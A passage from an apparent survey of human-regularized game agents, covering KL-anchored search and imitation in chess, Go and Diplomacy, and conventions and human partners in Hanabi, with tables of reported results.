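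The experiment cannot show whether human games make the blind spot smaller or larger, because it included no self-play network of the same design. Ju and colleagues guess, without testing it, that self-play would have made their mixed network harder to attack. Someone who believes that human priors reduce exploits would predict the opposite. Their games also began with the ring already on the board, so they could not show whether a network that imitates people is less likely to build the ring in the first place. A fair test would train two networks of the same design, one on human games and one by self-play, and then train a new adversary against each from an empty board.

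People can also help by choosing where self-play starts. KataGo begins some of its self-play games from positions it would otherwise rarely reach, including a notoriously complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions when they trained their vision transformer. It lost to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying that opening, then won a second game in which Li agreed to avoid it. Unlike a KL penalty, choosing starting positions does not discourage any move, so it should prevent few discoveries. But someone has to know about a blind spot before they can choose positions to address it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its cyclic weakness before their adversary did.

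## Play that is both strong and human-like in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Experiments that measure both strength and human-likeness can test whether staying close to human play always makes a program weaker. In board games, researchers usually measure human-likeness by move-matching accuracy. They give a program positions from recorded games and count how often its top-ranked move is the one the person played.

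### Programs that copy people

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine chess networks trained by behavioural cloning. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating band, from 1100 up to 1900. The networks predicted human moves best for players near their own band, with peak accuracies of 51% to 53%. The strongest version tested of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, reached 46%, and Stockfish reached 41%.

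These figures are evidence against a simple tradeoff between strength and human-likeness. Leela's peak accuracy in predicting human moves rose from 26% for a very weak version to 46% for the strongest, although it was never trained on human games. Chess sites usually weaken an engine by limiting how far ahead it searches, but this did not make Stockfish more human-like. It matched human moves 41% of the time when searching 15 moves deep and 35% when searching 5 deep.

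Copying has a different problem, which is that it struggles to match strong players. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia seems to play better than the people it copies when it mostly picks the move it rates most likely. Players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often sound. This advantage disappears at higher ratings. The 1900 network is hundreds of rating points weaker than the players it copies, except in bullet games, where nobody has time to plan. This exception suggests that the network falls short because it chooses from a single look at the board, while strong players calculate several moves ahead before trusting a tempting move.

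Maia's top rating band is well below expert level, so Allie, a larger imitator, is a better test of this explanation. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie on 91 million games across all ratings, with both players' ratings as inputs. Against opponents rated around 2500, with its own rating input set to match, Allie performed at only 2136. Always playing the most likely move raised that to 2260. Random slips therefore explain about a third of the shortfall, and most of the rest looks like missing calculation.

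### Tree search as a KL penalty

Monte Carlo tree search can supply the calculation, with the imitator as its prior. It chooses which move to try next by the same rule as AlphaGo, whose designers arrived at that rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the resulting visit counts approximately solve a KL-penalised problem:

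$$\max_{\pi}\left[\sum_a Q(a)\,\pi(a)-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\right],\qquad \lambda_N=c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the imitator, $c$ is the constant in the search rule, $N$ is the number of simulations so far and $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. As π(a) increases, the expression in brackets changes at the rate $Q(a)+\lambda_N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi(a)$. Replacing π(a) with the move's share of the visits so far, counting one extra visit for every legal move, gives exactly the search rule. Each simulation therefore goes to the move whose extra visits would improve the penalised score fastest.

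Jacob and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign before the divergence and a weight that grows in proportion to $c\sqrt{N}$. Both appear to be slips, because a plus sign would reward the search for abandoning human moves, and a growing weight would make play more human the longer the program searched. They do not affect the results, because the experiments use the ordinary search rule.

The correct weight starts to shrink once simulations outnumber legal moves. With 30 legal moves, it is about 0.088c after 50 simulations, 0.025c after 1,600 and 0.001c after a million. This is why AlphaGo could still play Move 37 despite the move's low prior. A designer who goes from 50 simulations to 1,600 must raise c from 2 to about 7 to keep the same pull towards human play.

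The penalty uses KL(reference policy‖trained policy), so it mainly stops the search from dropping moves that people play. The equivalence is also rough when the search runs few simulations. Grill and colleagues prove a limit on the error when the target policy stays fixed, but with 50 simulations and 30 moves, that limit allows a move's share of the simulations to differ from the target by up to 36 percentage points.

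### Stronger and more human at once

Jacob and colleagues added 50 simulations to three Maia networks and to a Go network they had trained on professional games. The table gives move-matching accuracy in per cent. A smaller c means a weaker human prior.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
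| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

For players rated 1900, moderate search raised accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3%, but search with the weakest prior lowered it to 52.4%. The gains are small but well above the standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy barely improved for players rated 1100, presumably because they calculate less. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and Jacob and colleagues attribute such results to search settings borrowed from ordinary engines.

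The gains in strength were much larger. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the same network without search while also predicting people's moves better. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because the raw network sampled its moves in proportion to their probabilities and so sometimes played one it rated as unlikely. The programs with search also played no games against people.

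The chess program Allie played 7,483 games against 2,412 Lichess players. Zhang and colleagues gave it an average of 50 search simulations per position, with more in positions where it predicted that a person would think for longer. Against opponents rated around 2500, this raised its performance rating from 2136 to 2528, while its accuracy at predicting human moves went from 55.7% to 55.9%. The same amount of search spread evenly over all positions reached only 2318, with the same accuracy. Allie therefore gained nearly 400 rating points without becoming less human-like, at least by this measure. Players liked its human style but complained about blunders late in the game, and they all knew they were facing a program.

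### Why calculation makes a copy more human

The most direct evidence comes from the strongest human players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) builds on Maia-3, a newer predictor of human moves. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish scores them, and a small network learns how far those scores should change Maia-3's probabilities. In blitz games by people rated above 3000 on Lichess, move-prediction accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Between 2500 and 2800, where Maia-3 was already reliable, Matilda cut a standard measure of prediction error by less than 1%.

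The Stockfish scores helped most in positions where Maia-3's top-ranked move lost to a tactic and the human player had avoided it. Correcting Maia-3's mistake in those positions would make a program both stronger and more human-like.

Cheating could produce the same pattern, since people who secretly consult an engine play engine moves. Carlson removed accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules, which made up most of the raw data above a rating of 3000, but some cheats may have gone undetected. Professional Go games from 2014 and 2015 provide a check, because superhuman Go programs were not yet available. Search improved predictions of those games about as much as it did for professional games from 2025. It made no clear difference to predictions of amateur games.

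For people rated above 3000, the move they played was among Maia-3's 16 candidates 99.7% of the time. So even at the top of human chess, playing better mostly means choosing well among moves that a model of human play already proposes. This weakens premise 3, that superhuman strategies are behaviours people rarely show, but only by analogy, because these players are not superhuman. Carlson measured only prediction, so this work doesn't show how well Matilda itself would play.

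Better imitation can raise accuracy without search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that their Maia-3 model reached 57.1% accuracy on the test positions where Allie with search reached 55.9%. The same network design added more than 100 rating points to Leela, which went on to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. However, Maia-3 learned from human games and the Leela network from self-play games, and no single agent in the study combined human compatibility with that level of performance.

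Some of what makes play human has little to do with finding good moves. Players choose differently when they are short of time, for example, and a deeper search would not show how. *Otter* (2026) predicts human moves from the previous 20 moves and the time left on the clock, and reports state-of-the-art accuracy with a network about a fifth the size of Maia-3.

### Diplomacy and its incompatible ways of playing

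Chess and Go have two players with opposite interests. In such games, self-play can in principle find an equilibrium strategy, one that does not lose on average whatever the opponent does, so there is no need to know how people play. Self-play has no such guarantee in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them together. Attacks often need support from another player's unit, and the support fails unless the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages.

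In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. Although DORA was superhuman, an opponent trained specifically to exploit it won 86% to 91% of their games, depending on DORA's settings.

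In the seven-player game, an agent's result depended on which agents it played against. The table gives the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another, where equal skill would earn 14.3%. DipNet imitates people, and SearchBot adds search to an imitator. The human-started agent used DORA's learning method but started from networks trained on human games, and it kept using the human-trained network to propose candidate actions.

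| One agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA scored above average against the weaker imitators and slightly below average against the SearchBots. But a lone SearchBot scored almost nothing against six DORAs, and a second DORA from a separate training run scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the first. Each run seems to have produced its own conventions about who attacks and who supports, and an agent that does not share them cannot get help.

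In Go, training without human games had no detectable disadvantage for AlphaGo Zero. In Diplomacy, it gave DORA skills that were of little use against players that had learned differently. The agent that started from human games did far better among SearchBot agents, but was no better suited to playing among DORA agents. A human anchor can therefore make an agent stronger among people simply by selecting the conventions they use.

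### The piKL rule

Ordinary tree search does not work when players move simultaneously, because an action's value depends on what the others are choosing at the same moment. Jacob and colleagues therefore developed piKL, which simulates the same turn many times. In every round, each player draws an action from its current policy. The program then updates each action's average value $Q(a)$ against what the others drew, and recalculates the policies. As the rounds add up, each policy approaches

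$$P(a)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with λ replacing β and long-run value replacing reward. The penalty is KL(trained policy‖reference policy), the reverse of the direction used in tree search, although Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical in their applications.

Suppose a Diplomacy player can hold a position, support a neighbour or send an army by sea, with expected scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. The imitation model assigns these options probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%.

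| Policy | Hold | Support | Sea | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.133 |
| λ = 0.1 | 43.6% | 42.4% | 14.0% | 0.163 |
| λ = 0.03 | 4.6% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 0.220 |
| λ = 0.01 | <0.1% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0.248 |

At λ = 0.1 the expected score is 23% higher than the imitator's, but holding is still the most likely action, so a move-matching test would show no change. Move-matching accuracy is a coarse measure of human-likeness, which could partly explain why agents in such experiments appear to get stronger without becoming less human-like.

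In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues measured accuracy on 226 human games and strength in 700 games against six imitators. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it beat search with no anchor by about 5% on score and 6% on accuracy. Between those two values, lowering λ weakened the anchor, which raised the score but reduced accuracy.

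Whether strength and human-likeness trade off depends on where the designer starts. Adding search to a pure imitator makes it stronger without reducing its accuracy, and adding a weak anchor to unanchored search improves both strength and accuracy. But between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, making an agent stronger does make it less human-like. In the chess results, accuracy similarly peaks at a moderate c, and weakening the prior further reduces accuracy even if it adds strength.

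The benefit of a weak anchor may also depend on opponents being human-like, because the anchor helps the program predict their moves. In a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL had only a slight advantage, scoring 32.9% while a similar agent with no anchor scored 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7.

We can learn little from these experiments about what discoveries an agent misses by staying close to human play. A turn in Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions, but the search considered at most 30 for each player, all drawn from the imitator. Even with λ = 0, the agent could not choose an action that the imitator had not proposed. Jacob and colleagues also tried KL-regularized search in the cooperative card game Hanabi (see "Private conventions and human partners in Hanabi").

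### Diplodocus and the tournament with people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the anchor during self-play. Its agent, Diplodocus, trained much as DORA did, but chose moves with a version of piKL that draws each player's λ from a range of values, because some people play conventionally and others calculate more. After the first turn, Diplodocus uses λ = 0.0001 to choose its own moves and values up to 0.1 to forecast other players' moves. The anchor therefore affects its forecasts much more than its own choices. Its candidate actions come from a network trained in self-play, so the imitator no longer limits them directly.

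In a varied pool of programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%. An agent with the same network design, which started from human games but had no anchor afterwards, scored 15%, and a retrained DORA scored 13%. Without the anchor, agents also drifted away from human play during training, so starting from human games was not enough to keep an agent compatible with people.

The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one anonymous agent. BRBot, one of the comparison agents, had learned the best response to six imitators. The researchers used Elo to rank the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games.

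| Agent | Rank | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 |

A person took second place. Each agent played only 50 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus outplays the best people, or even BRBot. The evidence that it outplays DORA is much stronger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

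The "High" and "Low" in the names refer to λ in training, where its smallest value was 0.01 for Diplodocus-High and 0.0001 for Diplodocus-Low. Diplodocus-High's stronger anchor did not detectably lower performance in either test, but the tournament's standard errors were 4 points, so a real drop of several points could have gone unnoticed.

DORA is weak evidence about what the anchor might have suppressed, because it may have found excellent strategies that depend on partners who play as it does. Those strategies would still have scored poorly in a game with six humans.

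## Private conventions and human partners in Hanabi

DORA's failure with unfamiliar partners is hard to isolate because Diplomacy players also compete. In a fully cooperative game, everyone shares one score, so researchers can measure how many points an agent loses when its partner changes and how much of that loss human data can recover.

### The lever game

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

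Self-play settles on one of the nine, because two copies of an agent can easily learn to pull the same lever. But nothing distinguishes these nine levers, so a second training run will probably settle on a different one. Agents from separate runs choose the same lever about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Two strangers can both single out only the odd lever, which is certain to earn them 0.9 if both reason this way. Self-play never chooses it, because two copies can earn more by agreeing on any of the others.

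Real levers usually have positions or labels, and people have habits about which one to pull. If more than 90% of people pulled the leftmost lever, an agent that did the same would earn more on average than it could by pulling the odd lever. It could learn that habit from a few recordings of people, but not from self-play.

For a designer who wants an agent that works with people, the self-play score is therefore a proxy reward, and a private convention is a kind of exploit. Unlike the hip-slide, a private convention is a problem only because the partner doesn't share it.

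### How a hint comes to mean something else

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, though most research uses two. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so that only their partner can see them. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The players build one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for every card they add, so a perfect game scores 25.

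On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card restores one token. The pair loses one of its three lives when either player plays a card that doesn't fit, and usually scores zero if it loses all three.

Hint tokens are too scarce to describe every card in full, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who is told that a card is green. If the partners have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the player also knows to play it.

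Self-play can attach almost any meaning to a hint. Suppose one copy of an agent happens to play its newest card slightly more often after hearing "yellow". The other copy then does better by saying "yellow" when the newest card is playable, which makes the first copy's habit more rewarding. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, mention agents that said "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, whatever its colour. In the Other-Play experiments, one agent named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

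### Strong pairs that fail with strangers

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) report in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that by 2019, agents combining self-play with search averaged 24.61 out of 25. Scores are much lower in cross-play, which pairs agents that did not train together. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with one self-play method, varying the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 with their own training partners and 2.52 with the others. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, had already found that separately trained agents scored only slightly above zero together.

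Good cross-play does not guarantee good play with people, though. The self-play agent that Hu and colleagues chose to test with people scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, but averaged 9.15 with people.

Go programs had no such trouble with human opponents, and Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small decision trees. They show that an agent that expects perfect play benefits from human mistakes when competing but does worse because of them when cooperating. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but a human mistake raises this to 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent heads for a branch worth 8 points, but the person does not do their part and both receive 1.

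They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by making and serving onion soup. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people and used them to train two clones. One clone was a training partner, and the other stood in for a person in the tests. Self-play agents scored far lower with the stand-in than with their own copies, and struggled to match a plain clone. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to work with the first clone did much better. With real people in place of the stand-in, the pattern was weaker but still appeared in most kitchens.

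Scores do not capture everything people want from a partner. In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues studied people playing Hanabi with learned and hand-written agents. People preferred the hand-written agents even though the scores were similar, according to the summary in *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026).

### Other-Play

The first remedy uses no human data. In Other-Play, an agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the training program randomly relabels the parts of the game that are interchangeable, separately for each copy. The agent looks for the policy

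$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers. If each copy pulls one of the nine with probability $m$ and the odd lever otherwise, the expected payoff is 0.9(1 − m)² + m²/9. This is highest at m = 0, so both copies learn to pull the odd lever.

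The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play can relabel them differently for each copy of an agent during training. One copy may see yellow where the other sees blue, so the two can't rely on a convention tied to a particular colour. The numbers can't be relabelled this way because a 1 must be played before a 2, and in practice Other-Play agents use number hints to tell a partner to play a card.

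Adding Other-Play to the 12-agent experiment raised cross-play from 2.52 to 15.32, while self-play barely changed (23.97 against 23.93). Cross-play reached 22.07 when the agents were also trained to predict whether their own cards were playable.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with the self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Pairs kept their points even if they lost all three lives. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. Its average is close to the 15 that *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives as the best average a rule-based agent had achieved with people.

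Relabelling colours only removes codes that treat one colour differently from another. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code would baffle a person, but shuffling the colours doesn't remove it because it treats every colour the same.

Researchers usually measure cross-play between agents trained with the same program and different random seeds, which may not show how well agents would play with partners built by another team. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) varied details of the training code, such as the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights, to imitate separate teams implementing Other-Play. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version of the code and 4.85 with partners from different versions. Changing the seed therefore seems a fair substitute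 for using independent programmers, at least for this method and game, though it is a much poorer substitute for testing with people.

### Off-belief learning

A player who hears a hint has to consider what sort of partner would give it, and in self-play the answer depends on whatever code the copies have developed. Off-belief learning fixes the answer in advance. When the agent interprets the past, it assumes that a fixed policy, π₀, chose every action. When it plans ahead, it assumes that both players will follow the policy it is learning, π₁:

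$$\pi_1(a)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a)}{T}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected score after action $a$ if players followed π₀ before it and follow π₁ afterwards, and $T$ is a small constant. This is also the form of the optimal policy under a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

If π₀ plays at random, the hint "green" means only that the card is green, because a random partner is equally likely to give that hint whether or not the card is playable. The agent still learns to give useful hints, since it expects its partner to act sensibly on the literal information.

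In principle, every training run reaches the same policy. The beliefs come from π₀, so the best last move does not depend on any convention the agents might invent. The best second-to-last move depends only on those beliefs and the best last move, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob wins 10 points for naming it correctly or loses 10 for naming the wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Agents trained together by self-play always use the light and score 10. But "on" means dog in some runs and cat in others, so agents from different runs win 10 or lose 10 about equally often. Agents trained by off-belief learning remove the barrier and score 5, whether they play with a copy of themselves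 or an agent from another run.

The agent that has learned this literal style, called level 1, can serve as π₀ for a second round of training. The resulting level 2 agent interprets hints as coming from someone who shares useful facts, and each higher level uses the one below it as π₀. Conventions reappear, but they develop from the literal meaning of hints instead of from accidents in training.

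The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column uses a behavioural clone of people who play on a board game website.

| Method | Own copy | Separate runs | Clone of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
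| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, a pair can score about 21 points with no conventions. By level 4, an agent paired with its copy scores as well as an Other-Play agent does with its own copy, and it scores almost as well with a partner from another run. Avoiding arbitrary codes therefore weakens agents very little in this game. Other-Play agents do well with each other but poorly with the clone, probably because they share a number-based style that people do not.

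### piKL3

Off-belief learning avoids arbitrary conventions, but it has no information about which conventions people use. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from human games instead. Its method, piKL3, builds on the piKL rule from Diplomacy, which weighs an action's value against how likely a model trained to imitate people is to choose it. The researchers first trained such a model on about 235,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. It scored 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself.

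The first step makes a better model of people. A search anchored to the clone plays 250,000 new games, with the strength of the anchor varied to imitate players of different skill. A second network then learns to copy these games. This model scores between 21.81 and 22.66 when it plays with itself, depending on the skill level it imitates.

In the second step, an agent learns by reinforcement to be a good partner for that model. Ordinary training would let it pick up odd actions that happen to make the model play slightly better but would confuse a person. To discourage this, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

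$$Q(a)+\lambda\ln\pi_{\text{clone}}(a),\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

If the clone would take one action 50% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, the agent prefers the rarer action only if it is worth at least 0.62 points more. The penalty mostly makes the agent choose what people do when two actions have nearly equal value, and the agent can still choose an unusual action for a large gain.

The third step is a search during play. People sometimes reach situations that never came up in training, where the agent's network can be badly wrong. The search looks a few moves ahead and overrides the agent's preferred action only if another looks much better.

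Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a simpler baseline, an agent trained without an anchor to be the best partner for the original clone. They recruited 56 testers of mixed ability, who each played one game with piKL3, one with the baseline and one with a human expert. The names were anonymous, and the agents paused before each move to disguise what they were. The first row of the table includes two newcomers.

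| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Experts played very well with each other but were poor partners for beginners. They share conventions that they have studied, and a beginner who hasn't learned them may take a hint literally and lose a life. The agents learned from a broader mix of players. Still, piKL3's lead of 2.64 points over the human experts is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two averages are independent, so 56 games each are too few to be confident that the lead is real. The difference between piKL3 and the baseline is much smaller than the margin of error.

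In a second trial, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the baseline (p = 0.097), and achieved perfect scores in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the baseline (p = 0.058). A one-point difference matters more near the top of the scale than lower down, but neither result meets the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three steps separately, so if piKL3 is better, its advantage could come from the improved model of people, the anchor or the search.

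### How much human data an anchor needs

Few tasks have 235,000 recorded examples of people cooperating. Dizdarević and colleagues set up their challenge to test how agents do with far fewer. They released 1,858 two-player games and used a much larger private collection to build proxies, which are agents that stand in for human partners.

The proxies began as clones trained on 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved through self-play under a penalty on KL(clone‖proxy). In self-play, the two proxies score 3 and 4 points more than their clones. They almost never lose all their lives, whereas the clones did so in 11% and 18% of games. But the proxies' accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 3 and 8 percentage points, to 63%.

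The next table gives average scores with these proxies. The last column is the error in predicting people's moves in games no agent had seen (lower is better).

| Agent | Human games | Score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Human-regularized self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
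| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone | 101,096 | 22.59 | 5.00 |

Human-regularized self-play also produced the proxies. With 1,858 human games, it scored 12.76, well below a method that used none. With 54 times as many, it produced agents that average 22.76 in self-play. An anchor's usefulness is limited by how well it models people, and a clone that scores 2.12 is a bad model of competent players. The challenge tested no amount of data in between, so the point at which an anchor becomes worthwhile in Hanabi could be anywhere from a few thousand games to tens of thousands. That point also varies with the task, since about 16 recordings per kitchen were enough to help in *Overcooked*.

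Training a best response made better use of the small dataset. The best-response agent needs the clone only as a practice partner, and can choose moves that the clone would never make. However, the two agents had different kinds of network, so the difference in their results may not be due only to the training method. In the three-player game, with 1,221 human games, human-regularized self-play scored higher than the best response, 14.03 to 11.89.

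The clone predicted human moves better than the other agents but played worst with the proxies. It can predict most moves correctly and still lose three lives in an unfamiliar situation. Off-belief learning predicted human moves less well than either the clone or the human-regularized agent, but it scored far more than the clone. Move-matching accuracy, the usual measure of human-likeness in chess and Go, is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can cooperate with people.

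All of these partners were proxies, which matters most for the agent in the last row. It learned from the same games as the proxies, so its score of 22.59 may partly reflect shared quirks of the data. The proxies also represent only one community, which follows a published set of strategies called the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between the proxies and real people to future work. In *Overcooked*, the benefit of human data shrank when real people replaced the proxy, and the same could happen here.

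Other methods try to prepare an agent for many kinds of partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in one *Overcooked* kitchen, an agent trained on a varied set of conventions did better with 25 people than people did on average with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). An agent trained by a different method, with a population of self-play partners, scored only 14.01 in the Hanabi challenge. Training with varied partners may be enough in a kitchen with a few sensible routines, but Hanabi has so many possible codes that a sample could easily miss the ones people use.

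### Measuring the conventions themselves

A drop in score shows that two players do not share a convention, but it does not identify the convention. Fukushima and colleagues measure conventions more directly. Each time a player plays a card, they calculate the probability that it will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If eight equally likely possibilities remain and three are playable, the probability of failure is 5/8. They then subtract the actual failure rate and call the difference the convention gap. A large gap means that players succeed more often than the literal information can explain.

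Pairs of people on hanab.live played cards with an average literal failure probability of 31.4%, but only 5.3% of those plays failed, a gap of about 26 percentage points. For off-belief agents, the gap grew from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. A gap can also arise because a partner tends to hint at playable cards, so it does not measure shared codes alone.

The gap also depends on the partner. In an older set of games, people played with three hand-written agents and took similar literal risks with each. When the agent gave informative hints without considering what the person would do next, 34.4% of the cards people played failed. With the two agents that chose hints to prompt a particular action, 14.4% and 17.6% failed. People evidently looked for an intention behind each hint and played badly when there was none.

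In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) ask which conventions people and off-belief agents share. The most important convention for both is that a colour hint means "play this card now". The gap for such plays is 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5 agents, which were trained without human games. This helps explain why off-belief learning did so well with the proxies. It seems that some human conventions are not arbitrary and that an agent can reach them by reasoning from the literal meaning of hints.

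The agents very rarely use the "finesse", a human convention in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different one. In 193 cases, people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint about another card. Based on the hints' literal content, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint, because it interprets every hint using a fixed policy that doesn't give hints this meaning.

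People invented the finesse and teach it to each other, but agents trained without human games did not find it. Anchoring an agent to human play might not pass it on, however. Clones trained on human games keep the common conventions but lose the ones particular to people, probably because those come up so seldom. Even with the finesse, people score lower overall than level 5 agents, which average 24.16 against 18.52 in the human games, though those games include players of all abilities.

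### Language models as partners

Language models have a different kind of human prior, learned from text. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in games with two to five players. The best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points when all players were the same model, well below specialised agents. But scores did not collapse when the researchers mixed models. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok 3 Mini 14.9, and replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7. Agents trained by self-play usually do much worse in mixed teams than with their own copies. The researchers mixed only this one pair of models, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are probably out of date.

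Language models can work well with each other more easily than with a specialist human community. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 5.43 with the two-player proxies in the coordination challenge. When Dizdarević and colleagues added a description of the H-Group conventions to its instructions, the score rose to 9.91 over 100 games, though more than half of those games still ended with no points. Yet the description replaced thousands of recorded games and explicitly named the conventions, including rare ones that a clone might never learn from examples.

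## Natural movement and human-like driving

Unlike a Go program, an agent that controls a simulated body or car can exploit errors in the simulator as well as errors in the reward. Recordings of real movement help with both, because a real body or car has already carried out every movement in them.

### Why simulated bodies move strangely

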